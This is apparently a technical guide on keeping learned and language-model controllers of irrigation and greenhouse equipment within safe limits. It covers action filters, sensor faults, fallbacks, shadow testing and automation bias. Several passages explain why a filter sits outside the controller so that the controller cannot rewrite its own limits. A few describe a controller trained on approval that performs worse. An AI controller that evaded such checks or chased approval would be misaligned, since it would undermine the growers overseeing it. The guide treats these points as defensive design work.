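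The gate sets no minimum irrigation amount, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues say that it doesn't guarantee against a water shortage. In one of their worked examples, the soil holds 19.7 mm of water, with a wilting point of 10.5 mm and a field capacity of 71.8 mm, so only 15% of the water available to the crop is left. The language model first proposes 8 mm, then 4 mm. It finally proposes nothing, after the simulation shows that the soil will stay above a lower threshold until the next day. The gate allows this, and would also have allowed more than 40 mm.

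### A worked case with both limits

Suppose a field has a wilting point of 60 mm, a field capacity of 120 mm and an allowable depletion of 50%, so the driest acceptable level is 90 mm. The soil probe reads 95 mm. The forecast is for 8 mm of useful rain, and the crop will use 7 mm before the next decision.

The upper limit is 120 − 95 − 8 = 17 mm. For the lower limit, it is safer to assume that the rain never arrives. Soil water would then fall to 88 mm, so the crop needs at least 2 mm. If the controller proposes 25 mm, the filter cuts it to 17 mm. If it proposes nothing, the filter raises the dose to 2 mm.

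The upper limit of the range includes rain because too much water could do harm, while the lower limit leaves it out so that the crop does not depend on it. At the upper limit, 95 mm in the soil plus 17 mm of irrigation and 8 mm of rain makes exactly 120 mm, before the crop has used any water.

Now suppose the probe reads 15 mm too low, so the soil really holds 110 mm. The correct maximum is 2 mm, but the filter still allows 17 mm. The extra 15 mm drains away and takes fertiliser with it. After the soil has drained back to field capacity, the probe still shows room for more water, so the filter will allow the same surplus the next day, even though its arithmetic is correct. A limit on the running total of irrigation would eventually stop the loss, because it doesn't depend on the probe.

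The two limits can also conflict. If the forecast rain is 30 mm instead of 8 mm, the upper limit is zero while the lower limit is still 2 mm. No dose satisfies both, so the farm needs a rule, written in advance, for which limit takes priority. Mímir avoids this conflict only because zero is always in its range.

In this case a delay solves the problem. The soil is 5 mm above the depletion limit and the crop uses 7 mm a day, so the soil will reach the limit in about 17 hours if use is even. The filter can wait, read the rain gauge and give the 2 mm only if the rain hasn't come. When waiting isn't possible, the choice depends on the harm from each mistake. A small dose before heavy rain wastes some water, while withholding a dose from a crop near its wilting point may reduce the harvest. The lower limit should usually take priority in dry soil, though on a waterlogged clay field a grower might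 reasonably choose the opposite.

Formal methods have the same problem. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note that a common type of filter can have no solution when its safety limits conflict with the limits of the equipment. For systems that follow linear equations, they derive tests that identify some of these conflicts in advance.

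### DRLIC on six almond trees

Ding's test of DRLIC was an early outdoor trial of a learned irrigation controller with a filter to check its actions. Every night at eleven, a reinforcement learning policy chose how long to run each sprinkler. Ding trained the policy in a simulator with ten years of weather data, because he calculated that training in a real orchard, with one decision a day, would take 384 years.

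Before each irrigation, a soil model predicted the next night's soil water from the current reading, the policy's proposed dose, the rain and the crop's water use. If the prediction fell below the depletion limit, the system discarded that dose and used a weather-based rule, which replaced the water lost since the previous day. The policy resumed control the following night.

The model was a short formula fitted to two months of measurements from the trees. For one tree, each extra inch of irrigation or rain raised the next night's predicted soil water by only 0.29 inches. Ding doesn't explain the rest, which may have drained, evaporated or missed the probes. A filter that assumes every millimetre stays in the root zone, as the worked case does, could set the minimum irrigation too low. For that tree, making up a 2 mm shortfall would take about 7 mm of irrigation.

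The outdoor trial tested three controllers for 15 days, each on two young almond trees in raised beds. DRLIC used 9.52% less water than the weather-based rule and 3.79% less than a controller that reacted to soil probes. Its trees stayed above the depletion limit throughout. The fallback took over on days 2 and 14, when wind speeds were 7.2 and 11.9 miles per hour, compared with an average of 2.8.

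The trial shows that a learned policy, a veto and a fallback can run together on real valves. It provides little evidence of water savings, because each controller had only two trees, which can easily differ by 10% regardless of the controller, and 15 days is too short to measure a harvest.

Ding also simulated a 246-day season. Soil moisture fell below the depletion limit on 21 days without the filter and on none with it. However, the filter used the same soil model as the simulator, so its predictions were more accurate than they would be in an orchard.

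The veto also has two gaps. It tests only the lower limit, although Ding describes it as protection against both too little and too much water. As written, the test also adds up the shortfalls across all the irrigation regions and counts a surplus as a negative shortfall, so an inch too much water at one tree can cancel out an inch too little at another. A filter should test each region separately.

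Liu, Zhang and colleagues later rebuilt DRLIC as one of the controllers to compare with Mímir. In their replay, it applied an average of 0.35 mm of water, against 5.32 mm in the historical schedules, and had the highest cost of any controller they report. Every controller had the same upper limit on water, but an upper limit can't stop a controller from applying too little. Their version was trained for different crops and sites than Ding's orchard system, so the result is stronger evidence of the risk of one-sided limits than of a problem with that system.

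### What different filters guarantee

Clipping is the simplest filter, and researchers have developed several others that provide guarantees about the system's state as well as the command.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Every command is within the range | The range suits the crop and the readings behind it are right |
| Control barrier function | The state stays inside a chosen set | A model of how actions change the state, bounded disturbances, and equipment strong enough to respond |
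| Shielding | Actions and states never break a written rule | A simplified model that includes everything the real system might do |
| Predictive safety filter | States and commands stay within limits, with a stated probability | A model with known uncertainty, and a safe condition that the system can reach and maintain |

A control barrier function measures how far the system is from its limit. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, describe how such a function lets engineers design a controller that keeps the state inside a chosen set. They also study what happens when the real system differs somewhat from the model. For decisions made at regular intervals, the condition is

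$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_t), \qquad 0<\gamma\le 1$$

where h is the safety margin and γ is the largest share of the margin that one step can use up. In the worked case, the margin above the depletion limit is 95 − 90 = 5 mm. With γ = 1, the soil can fall right to the limit, so the minimum dose is 2 mm as before. With γ = 0.5, at least 2.5 mm of margin has to remain, and the minimum rises to 4.5 mm. The filter starts adding water earlier and more gently.

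Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* that other filters based on a set of safe states typically act only at the edge of that set. Their design adds a single number that controls how early the filter intervenes, and it guarantees that the limits hold as long as disturbances stay within known bounds. The guarantee would not apply on a day hot and windy enough to exceed those bounds.

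How the equipment responds also matters. A boiler warms the pipes before it warms the air, so a command to the boiler only indirectly affects the air temperature, which is the quantity with a limit. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) extends the theory to such indirect effects and to equipment with limited power.

Shielding suits rules about sequences of actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a rule that a valve, once opened, stays open for at least three seconds. Software works out in advance which actions could lead to a broken rule, assuming that the environment always responds in the worst possible way. At run time, the shield either gives the controller a list of safe actions or corrects an unsafe choice before it is carried out. On a farm with a tank that refills only at night, a shield could block an afternoon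 irrigation that would leave too little water for the morning, even if the dose was within the size limit that clipping enforces.

A predictive safety filter looks several steps ahead. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, have the software search at each step for a complete backup plan:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_{\text{proposed}}-u_0\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\;\; x_i\in X,\;\; u_i\in U,\;\; x_N\in X_{\text{safe}}$$

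The software plans under constraints like those in model predictive control, but it aims to stay as close as possible to the controller's proposal. The plan has to end in a condition that a simple backup controller can maintain indefinitely. If the software finds a plan, it applies the first action. If it can't, it follows the rest of the last good plan, and then the backup controller takes over. The full version tightens the limits to allow for uncertainty in the model.

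Suppose the pump in the worked case will be out of service for the next two days. Today's dose has to keep the soil from falling below the limit over three days, during which the crop will use 21 mm. Assuming no rain, the minimum dose is 90 − (95 − 21) = 16 mm. A filter that looks only one day ahead would let the controller give 2 mm, and the soil would be 14 mm below the limit by the time the pump was working again.

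These guarantees depend on the model's accuracy. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, acknowledge that minor differences between the model and reality can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second calculation with soft limits, which always has a solution and steers the system back to where the original filter works.

The requirement for a safe final condition is hard to meet on a farm. A crop keeps using water and a greenhouse keeps gaining or losing heat, so switching everything off is safe only for a while. A car can usually stop, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) relies on this to obtain a provably valid filter for simulated vehicles, by checking that each one could still come to rest safely. A farm is more like an aeroplane, which can't stop in mid-air. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that send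 an aeroplane into a safe holding circle. The farm's equivalent is a routine known to keep the crop alive, such as the grower's own schedule.

For irrigation, clipping with both limits and a prediction a few days ahead is probably enough. A shield can use a coarse model if its estimates are cautious, though this narrows the range of permitted actions. With soil water, a generous estimate of crop use narrows the range by a few millimetres. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), who worked on greenhouse climate control, object that barrier functions and shields typically need a highly precise model. This is a fair concern for a greenhouse in which temperature, humidity and ventilation all affect one another.

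### Penalties during training

Programmers can train a controller to avoid bad actions instead of filtering them out. Liu, Fan and colleagues did this with the violation budget in the simulated lettuce greenhouse. They set the budget at 0.7, measured as a weighted combination of temperature, humidity and CO₂ violations. Over 40 simulated days, the final controller's violations averaged 0.698, compared with 0.858 for a controller trained with a fixed penalty.

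The controller therefore used nearly the whole budget, as designed. The results varied by about 0.03 between runs, so some runs probably exceeded the budget. Humidity violations fell by 20%, but temperature violations fell by only 9%, because the budget limits their total and fewer violations of one kind leave room for more of the other.

A budget also doesn't distinguish many small violations from a few large ones. With the weights that Liu, Fan and colleagues use, and ignoring any discounting of later violations, a budget of 0.7 would allow either 70 hours at 1 °C too warm or seven hours at 10 °C too warm, though the second could do far more damage to a crop. An action filter with a fixed upper limit would treat the two cases differently.

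The simulation also made control easier by giving the controller a perfect six-hour weather forecast, though each run added some random variation to the weather and the greenhouse model. Conditions in a real greenhouse would be less predictable, and a penalty applied during training does not block a bad command when something unexpected happens.

The two methods work well together. Training with a budget should produce a controller that rarely proposes extreme actions, and the filter handles the exceptions. Without such training, a controller may propose actions at or beyond its limits all day, and the small deviations add up.

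### Why the filter sits outside the learned model

A supplier may retrain a controller every few weeks, and the controller's behaviour can change in ways nobody predicted. If the safety check were part of the same model, engineers would have to test it again after each update. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers don't have to verify a separate filter again when the main controller changes. The filter is also easier to test, because it doesn't have to decide how to grow a good crop. An engineer can check the irrigation calculation by hand and test the filter on thousands of extreme readings and proposals in an afternoon.

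Separation also prevents the controller from rewriting its own limits. Mímir stores lessons from earlier seasons and adds them to the language model's instructions, so the language model's proposals change over time, but the soil model, the limits and the final gate stay fixed. If the language model's answer is malformed, the software switches to a fixed fallback procedure instead of guessing what it meant. A watchdog, a program that checks whether the system is still running properly, also runs outside the language model.

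The filter should be the only program with permission to send commands to the valves and the climate computer. If the controller has its own password for the equipment, a programming error can bypass every check. The filter should also keep running when the controller crashes or loses its internet connection, which is easier if the filter runs on a computer at the farm.

Replacing the filter's calculations with another neural network would lose much of the benefit. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* reports that a learned filter greatly reduced violations in simulation, but without a formal guarantee. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues offer a learned approximation for systems that need very fast answers, but say the guarantee applies only to the exact version. A farm that makes a decision every five minutes has plenty of time to run the exact version.

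Separate software doesn't help if the controller and the filter read the same faulty probe. The controller will propose too much water and the filter will approve it. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that a filter adds to confidence in a controller but can't replace it. At least one limit should therefore work without the sensor the controller relies on. A clock and a water meter are enough to enforce a daily minimum and maximum amount of water.

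### Stuck, missing and drifting sensors

The width of the allowed range shows how much sensor error the filter can tolerate. In the worked case it runs from 2 to 17 mm, and its width is

$$I_{\max}-I_{\min} = (FC - L) - P - E$$

where E is the crop's water use. The probe reading cancels out as long as neither limit is at zero. If the probe may be wrong by e in either direction, a careful filter raises the minimum by e and lowers the maximum by e. The 15 mm range disappears when e exceeds 7.5 mm.

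Many probes are less accurate than that. Ding bought research-quality sensors with a stated accuracy of 3%. If this means three percentage points of soil volume, the error over his 600 mm root zone could reach 18 mm. His loam had about 60 mm between field capacity and the depletion limit, so a filter there could still work in the same weather. The field in the worked case has only 30 mm and would need a more accurate probe, or a calibration against soil samples from the site.

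| Fault | How the filter can detect it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing reading | The timestamp is too old | Estimate the soil water from irrigation, rain and crop use; fall back when the range closes |
| Stuck reading | The value doesn't fall on a hot day or rise after irrigation | Ignore the probe and fall back until someone has checked it |
| Sudden jump | The change is larger than irrigation, rain and crop use could cause | Discard the reading, then compare with a second probe |
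| Slow drift | Disagreement with a second probe, drainage, pot weight or a soil sample | Widen the error margin, then recalibrate |

A missing reading is the easiest fault to handle, because the filter can check how old the last value is. Suppose the last reading was accurate and the possible error in the estimate grows by 2 mm a day. With the same weather, the range in the worked case would shrink to nothing on the fourth day. The farm can base its time limit on this calculation instead of picking a round number such as 24 hours.

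A stuck probe is more dangerous because its value looks plausible. Suppose the probe sticks at 95 mm and the controller gives only the 2 mm minimum to a crop that uses 7 mm a day. The soil will lose 5 mm a day and, without rain, reach the wilting point in a week while the log shows a steady 95 mm. The filter can catch this by checking how the readings change. An identical reading is suspicious after a day in which the crop should have used 7 mm, and so is one that doesn't respond to a large dose of water. A similar test might have caught the problem at Bleiswijk, where an algorithm stopped irrigating after staff moved its pots, since plants that get no water should keep getting lighter.

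Drift is the hardest fault to detect. A probe that drifts by 0.5 mm a day will be wrong by 15 mm after a month, but no single day's change will look odd. Comparing the readings with a running water balance is of limited help, because a 10% error in the estimate of crop water use makes the balance wrong by 0.7 mm a day, which is more than the drift. Someone therefore has to check the probe from time to time by taking a soil sample or weighing a pot.

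A second probe is a good investment despite its price. The two probes in each of Ding's sprinkler nodes cost $250 of the node's $295, and they sat at different depths, so neither was a spare for the other. With two probes at the same depth, the filter can use the wetter reading to set the maximum dose and the drier one to set the minimum. If they read 95 and 110 mm in the worked case, both limits come to exactly 2 mm. If they disagree by more than that, no dose is safe by both readings, and the filter should fall back and alert the grower. Averaging 95 and 110 mm would give 102.5 mm, which may not match the soil whichever probe is accurate.

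### Designing the fallback

The fallback has to work without whatever has just failed. DRLIC's weather-based rule still works when a soil probe breaks, because it uses data from a weather station to replace the previous day's water loss. It tends to give too much water. In the almond trial, the soil under the two trees it controlled was well above field capacity. Overwatering is acceptable for a few days but could harm the roots over a season, so the fallback also needs a daily maximum and a time by which a person has to take over. Any water it gives should count towards the running total.

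DRLIC handed control back to the policy after one night. Hobbs and colleagues call this unlatched operation. A latched fallback keeps control until a specific condition is met. Handing control back at once makes sense after a single excessive proposal. After a sensor fault, the fallback should stay latched until someone has inspected the probe, because a loose connection can produce good readings for an hour and then fail again.

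The filter should check the fallback's action too, at least against the fixed limits. Ding's description of DRLIC includes no check on the replacement dose. If the fallback's action also breaks a limit, the last resort is to raise an alarm and switch each piece of equipment to a preset action. In the example tomato zone, the climate computer could bypass the filter, hold the grower's fixed heating setpoint and give a shot of water every half hour during the day.

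Some protection should be built into the equipment. An ordinary electric irrigation valve needs constant power to stay open, so it shuts when the power fails. Ding used latching valves, which save battery power because they need only a brief pulse to open or close. But a latching valve stays open if the power fails during irrigation. He gave each node a solar panel and a battery so that it could still close the valve.

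A lost radio message can have the same effect. Ding's sprinklers deliver about 27 mm an hour, so a valve that stays open for an hour after missing its "off" command would exceed the 17 mm limit in the worked case by at least 10 mm. It is safer to send the valve a duration, such as 20 minutes, and have a timer beside it shut off the water.

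## Running the shadow test and the recommendation stage

An engineer can test the action filter with invented readings, but the controller also needs testing with the farm's own sensors, weather and crop, first in shadow mode and then in recommendation mode.

### From cars to hospitals

Chapman (2016) reported Tesla's plan to run self-driving software in "shadow" mode in every car it made, logging when the software might have avoided or caused an accident. *Tesla letter reveals how customer-owned cars test AV tech in shadow mode* (Evans, 2018) describes a letter from the company to California's Department of Motor Vehicles about its testing over the following year. The method appeals to safety researchers because the alternatives are weak. *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (2021), a doctoral thesis from Darmstadt, notes that the credibility of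 both road tests and simulations is in doubt, despite the enormous effort put into them.

Hospitals call the same procedure a silent trial. The software makes predictions about real patients as they arrive, but the clinicians treating them don't see the predictions. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' kidneys and predicts which have a blockage that will need surgery. On images set aside from its training data, the model scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the silent trial, from August to December 2020, it scored 0.50. It labelled all 523 kidneys as blocked, when only 136 were.

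The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the blockage on the right side. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the score only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and converting them raised the score to 0.84. If a greenhouse's moisture probe reports the percentage of soil volume and the controller's training data used the percentage of field capacity, the greenhouse could have the same problem, and no test on the old data would reveal it.

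A fault like this depends on the site, so a supplier's test at another greenhouse is a poor substitute for a local one. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, argue for local evaluation of medical AI on similar grounds. Farms have no settled protocol to copy. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025, but no formal guidelines for running them. Nearly all the trials reported technical scores, but far fewer checked the software's outputs against the actual condition of the hospital's patients.

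### Setting up the test

The farm first has to cut the write path, the route by which commands reach the equipment. A "don't send" option in the controller's software is too weak, because an update can reset it. The climate computer should give the controller an account that can read data but can't change settings, and someone should try to send a command through that account to confirm that it's blocked.

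The climate computer at Great Lakes Greenhouses, a large cucumber grower in Ontario, had no interface for other programs. Engineers at the AI supplier Koidra built software that reads the computer's screen and operates it much as a person would, according to the company's report *Energy-efficient AI-powered Autonomous Greenhouses* (Tran, 2025). This software could change a setpoint by entering a number in the wrong box, so a shadow test there would need a login without permission to change anything.

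The next step is to freeze the software version. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a medical review, calls for a locked model at this stage, meaning that nobody changes it during the test. A controller that uses a language model needs a fixed version of that model and a saved copy of any notes it keeps between seasons. If engineers fix a fault, they need to test the repaired controller on fresh data. Kwong and colleagues, for example, corrected the images, retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on new patients, in which the image-only version scored 0.92.

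The controller should receive only data that was available at the time. At two in the morning, that includes the evening's forecast but not the temperature the weather station recorded at dawn. A live test ensures this, but engineers often rerun the log later to try out an improved version, and they can easily include data that arrived late. If a laboratory sends the results for Monday's drainage water on Thursday, the controller shouldn't have them when the rerun reaches Tuesday. The log therefore needs to record when each reading arrived as well as when the measurement was taken.

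The filter should run as if the test were live. Several of its limits depend on earlier actions, so it needs its own ledger of the actions it would have permitted. Suppose the controller in the example tomato zone proposes staying 2 °C above plan all week, while the grower stays on plan. If the filter adds up the actual deviations from plan, the total stays at zero and the filter never intervenes. If it adds up the deviations it would have permitted, the total reaches the limit of 10 degree-days on the fifth day, as it would in live operation. The ledger is only an approximation, because the air and soil readings still result from the grower's settings.

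A shadow log can be ambiguous when the controller chooses steps instead of targets. In *Grower-in-the-loop interactive reinforcement learning for greenhouse climate control*, Xiao, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained such controllers in a simulated lettuce greenhouse. Each hour, the controller could raise or lower the temperature setpoint by 2 °C or leave it unchanged. If a shadow log shows "raise by 2 °C" at one, two and three o'clock, the controller may be recommending a total increase of 6 °C, or repeating one 2 °C increase that the grower never made. Recording the resulting setpoint each time removes the ambiguity.

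The grower shouldn't see the proposals during the test. A grower who reads "no water needed" every morning may start to water less, and the log will then record agreement that the controller caused. In the kidney trial, a separate research team recorded the predictions.

The shadow test is also the time to see how the controller handles bad data, since its mistakes can't affect the equipment. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* requires researchers to document stress tests, on inputs such as badly distorted images, before the software moves beyond the silent stage. On a farm, engineers can run a second copy of the controller and simulate faults in its inputs, such as a stuck probe or a missing forecast. Some faults will also occur on their own. In Koidra's early testing, disconnected sensors reported abnormally low leaf temperatures, and the team had to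 add software to detect and ignore them.

### What to log

The table shows what the log might hold for the decision at two in the morning.

| Field | Example entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| State | Air 16.6 °C, measured at 1:59, received at 2:00; forecast issued at 8 p.m. | Engineers can rerun the decision with the same information |
| Versions | Controller 3.2, filter 1.4 | Keeps results from different software apart |
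| Proposal | 17.5 °C | The controller's own judgement |
| Filtered proposal | 16.6 °C, cut by the rate limit | What the climate computer would have received |
| Grower's action | 16.5 °C, set at 4 p.m. the day before | Separates a new decision from a standing setting |
| Outcome | Air 16.5 °C at 3 a.m.; 1.1 new fruit clusters that week | The result of the grower's action, not of the proposal |

It is easy to leave out of the log when the grower made each decision. If the AI's recommendation differs from the current setting at two in the morning, while the grower is asleep, the grower chose that setting the previous afternoon, when the forecast may have been different. A short note of the grower's reasons, at least for the larger changes, helps a great deal when someone reads the log months later.

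Engineers can still use the outcome to test part of the controller. If the controller contains a model of the greenhouse, they can enter the settings the grower used, have the model predict the temperature an hour ahead, and compare the prediction with the measurement. A model that predicts poorly here is unlikely to predict better when the controller chooses the settings. *AI as an intervention* similarly recommends that a silent trial measure an early result that correlates with the outcome that matters. It also recommends using past records to estimate the effects of actions that nobody took, which is a much harder problem.

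The log should also record how long each decision took, how often an input was missing, and how often the zone was outside the conditions the controller was built for. A controller that must make a decision every five minutes fails the test if it sometimes takes six, even if the decisions are good.

### Sorting the disagreements

For each decision, the disagreement d is the controller's proposal minus the grower's action. Two averages over n decisions are useful:

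$$\text{direction}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \qquad\qquad \text{size}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |d_i|$$

Both can look fine overall and hide a serious problem. The table gives invented results for 60 days of irrigation, during which the grower gave each plant about 400 mL a day.

| Condition | Days | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 30 | +30 mL | 35 mL |
| Bright | 24 | −20 mL | 25 mL |
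| Very hot | 6 | −70 mL | 70 mL |
| All days | 60 | 0 mL | 34.5 mL |

On average, the controller would have given exactly as much water as the grower, and the typical difference was under 9%. But on each of the six hottest days it would have given much less, when the plants needed water most. Analysts should therefore break the results down by weather, growth stage and equipment state before looking at the total.

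Engineers should calculate these figures from the controller's unfiltered proposals. The filter in the example zone moves every proposal to within 20% of the grower's plan, so even a controller that proposed random numbers would look fairly sensible after filtering.

Growers should then judge who was right without knowing which choice was the AI's. Otherwise some will defend their colleague and others will defer to the computer. Each reviewer gets the readings and forecast from the time of the decision, along with the two options in random order, and picks one, both or neither. Both options should have the same number of decimal places, because growers rarely choose a value like 17.46 °C and it would identify the AI's choice. The sheet should leave out what happened afterwards, since that would reveal which option was carried out. At least two growers should judge each case, and none of them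 should have made the original decision.

Thousands of cases are too many to review, so a reasonable sample includes the largest disagreements under each condition, a random selection of the other disagreements, and some cases in which the controller and the grower agreed, to catch mistakes they share. The sample should come from many different days, because twelve disagreements on one cloudy afternoon probably have the same cause and provide little more evidence than one. Even then, the results will be rough. If reviewers prefer the AI's choice in 26 of 40 cases, the true rate could be between about 50% and 80%.

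A disagreement may also come from different aims. Xiao and colleagues point out that growers may put crop health ahead of profit, because a crop takes months and prices are uncertain. Those growers will find a controller built to maximise profit reckless, while its designers will find the growers' choices wasteful. The farm has to choose its aim before it can count the controller's or the grower's decision as an error.

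### Why agreement is weak evidence

Suppose the log holds 1,000 decisions, and the grower changed the setting in 50 of them. The controller also proposed 50 changes, 15 of which matched the grower's. The two agree in 930 cases, or 93%, but a script that never changes anything would agree with the grower in 950, or 95%. A farm needs a grower to recognize when a change is necessary, and the controller missed 35 of the 50 times the grower thought one was.

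Growers also make mistakes, and a controller trained on their records will tend to repeat them. Training a controller to win a grower's approval can lower its performance too. In a simulation by Xiao and colleagues, a simulated grower approved any action that brought the climate closer to the best conditions for growth at that moment. A controller trained only to win this approval scored 0.71 guilders per square metre, counting profit minus a penalty for breaking climate limits, while an ordinary reinforcement learning controller scored 1.91. The simulated grower's advice was sensible for the plants, but it ignored the cost of heating and CO₂. A real grower would surely be less single-minded, so we can't infer much about real farms from the size of the gap.

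The kidney trial had a milder form of the same problem. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as blocked if the patient eventually needed an operation, so whether a prediction counted as correct depended partly on the surgeons' decisions. But whether the kidney was actually blocked didn't depend on the surgeons seeing the prediction. A farm controller's proposals would change the crop itself, so there is less to check them against.

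Low agreement does have some value as a warning. If the controller's decisions differ from an experienced grower's half the time, something is probably wrong with its data or objectives, and it is much better to find that out in shadow mode than after the controller is running the farm.

### How long to run it

The test should last at least one whole crop to cover every growth stage. But one crop isn't enough to separate the effects of growth stage from those of season. If a grower always plants in December, the controller's data will include young plants only in dull weather and ripe fruit only in summer, so the controller could make mistakes with a late planting.

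It helps to draw up a grid of growth stages against weather and count the days in each cell. Cells with no days should stay blank. Kwong and colleagues left the result blank for one postal district because it had no blocked kidneys for their model to catch. Cells with very few cases need almost as much caution. Their model caught 100% of the blocked kidneys in girls, but there were only six. A model that catches 61% would still catch all six about one time in twenty.

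Rare events take a surprisingly long time to appear. If something happens on a share p of days, independently from one day to the next, the chance of seeing it at least once in n days is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A pump that fails once every 200 days on average has a 26% chance of failing during a 60-day test. The test would have to run for about 600 days to have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. Engineers can simulate the failure on a copy of the controller in a few minutes, so there is no point in waiting for a real one.

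Extreme weather is harder to simulate realistically, but the farm can replay its records from the hottest week of the previous summer, along with the weather service's original forecasts. This shows whether the controller's proposals would have been sensible that week, though not how the plants would have responded to them.

A shadow test takes few resources to continue, so it doesn't have to end when the controller gains authority. A controller that has done well in spring could run the heating in spring, then return to shadow mode in July until it has a summer of results. The exit criteria should set how many days each cell needs and how good the results must be.

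### When the learner takes control

*Stepping Out of the Shadows* (Gassert and Althoff, 2024) uses "shadow mode" to mean a way of training a reinforcement learning policy on a real system. At every step, an existing controller and the learner each propose an action, and the system carries out the learner's action if the learner predicts that it will do better. Because the learner sometimes controls the system, this is not a passive test.

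They tried two ways of deciding who acts. In one, the learner outputs an extra number between 0 and 1, and its action goes through if this number is above a threshold. In the other, the software estimates the future reward Q from each action a in the current state s, and picks the larger:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_t^{\text{learner}} & \text{if } Q(s_t, a_t^{\text{learner}}) > Q(s_t, a_t^{\text{existing}}) \\ a_t^{\text{existing}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

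The test was a simple game in which a point moves across a square towards a goal, usually with a wall somewhere in the square. The existing controller heads straight for the goal and gets stuck if the wall is in the way. With the second method, the learner took over mainly behind the wall and handed back control once the point had got round it. The combination beat the existing controller on its own, even though that controller still made over 90% of the moves. When the learner trained alone and was rewarded only for reaching the goal, it learned nothing useful.

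This is a clever way to train a policy, but on a farm it would be live control. If a greenhouse needed a decision every five minutes and the learner made 5% of them, it would make about 14 a day. It would act more often early on, when it has learned least, because its reward estimates start out random. It would also take over based on its own estimates, with no independent check. A farm using this method would need the limits and filter of a bounded autopilot from the first day. When a supplier reports that a controller has spent a year in shadow mode, a buyer should ask whether any of its outputs reached the equipment.

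### What the grower's answers show

Recommendation mode tests how the controller's advice changes the grower's decisions. *TRIAGE*, a paper on medical AI, separates tests like this from silent ones, which measure only the software's predictions. Both are necessary, because growers may ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

A grower can't answer a question every five minutes, so it is more practical to combine the proposals into a daily plan, with a temperature line for day and night and a volume of water. A 90-day crop then produces 90 plans to judge, far fewer than a shadow test does, but a person considers each one.

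| Response | What it may show | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | The advice is good | The grower was busy, or would have done the same anyway |
| Edits | The direction is right and the size is wrong | The grower knows something the sensors don't, such as a crew working in the zone |
| Rejects | The advice is bad | The grower has a different aim, or doesn't trust the system yet |
| Doesn't answer | The message came at a bad time | The grower has stopped reading the messages |

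Edits are usually the most informative. The controllers in Xiao and colleagues' greenhouse had 27 possible actions each hour, from three choices each for temperature, CO₂ and ventilation. A rejection rules out one of the 27, while an edit identifies the one the grower wanted. In their simulation, a neural network could learn to predict the grower's advice from fairly few examples, especially when the software requested advice on the cases where its estimated error was highest. It had more trouble learning the grower's ratings of good and bad. It is therefore worth asking growers what they would do instead, most often in the cases the software is likely to predict worst.

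It also matters how a supplier uses these answers. Xiao and colleagues compared three methods, all with simulated growers. The final controller scored 8.4% higher than an ordinary one when the advice influenced which actions it tried during training. It scored 6.8% higher when the software sometimes replaced its choice with the action the grower would probably rate highest. It did 9.4% worse than the ordinary controller when the grower's ratings became part of the score it was trying to maximise.

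The reported gains are probably somewhat overstated. Xiao and colleagues tried four levels of influence for each method and reported the best, judged on the same seven simulated winter crops. Averaged over the four levels, the 8.4% gain falls to about 5%. The amount of advice was also unrealistic. The simulated grower was available at every step and advised on 400,000 hourly decisions during training, which would take a real grower more than 45 years. Still, the loss from using approval as a score appeared at all four levels, which is a good reason not to retrain a controller simply to get more acceptances.

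### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's suggestion without checking it properly. It makes the acceptance rate hard to interpret. Suppose a share q of the proposals is good, and the grower really checks a share v of them, accepting the good ones and rejecting the bad. The grower accepts everything else unread. The acceptance rate is then

$$A = 1 - v\,(1-q)$$

If 80% of the advice is good and the grower checks all of it, the acceptance rate is 80%. If the grower checks only half and accepts the rest, the rate rises to 90%, and if the grower checks a quarter, it rises to 95%. An acceptance rate that climbs over the season could therefore mean that the controller is improving or that the grower has stopped paying attention, which is quite likely after two months of mostly sensible advice.

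One way to tell them apart is to plant a few deliberately wrong proposals. The software blocks any that the grower accepts, so they never reach the crop, and the share that the grower catches is an estimate of v. If the grower accepts 95% of the real proposals but catches only 10 of 40 planted ones, v is about 0.25 and the formula gives q = 80%. With only 40 planted proposals, the true value of q could be anywhere from about 65% to 88%. The planted mistakes also have to be as hard to spot as real ones, because even a grower who barely checks would reject a setpoint of 45 °C. Growers should know in advance that some proposals will be deliberately wrong, or they may stop trusting the system when they find out.

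A gentler method is to have the grower enter a plan before seeing the controller's, perhaps on one day in ten, chosen at random. If growers accept 95% of proposals but their own plans match only 70% of them, seeing the advice has changed their minds about a quarter of the time. These changes may be for the better, and a blind review of those cases can help show whether they are.

When nobody responds to a proposal on the screen, the safer default is to keep the grower's existing plan in force. If proposals take effect automatically, the AI is controlling the farm without anyone having decided that it should. Very fast approvals are also a warning sign, because nobody can check a day's climate plan in two seconds.

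### Late and partial execution

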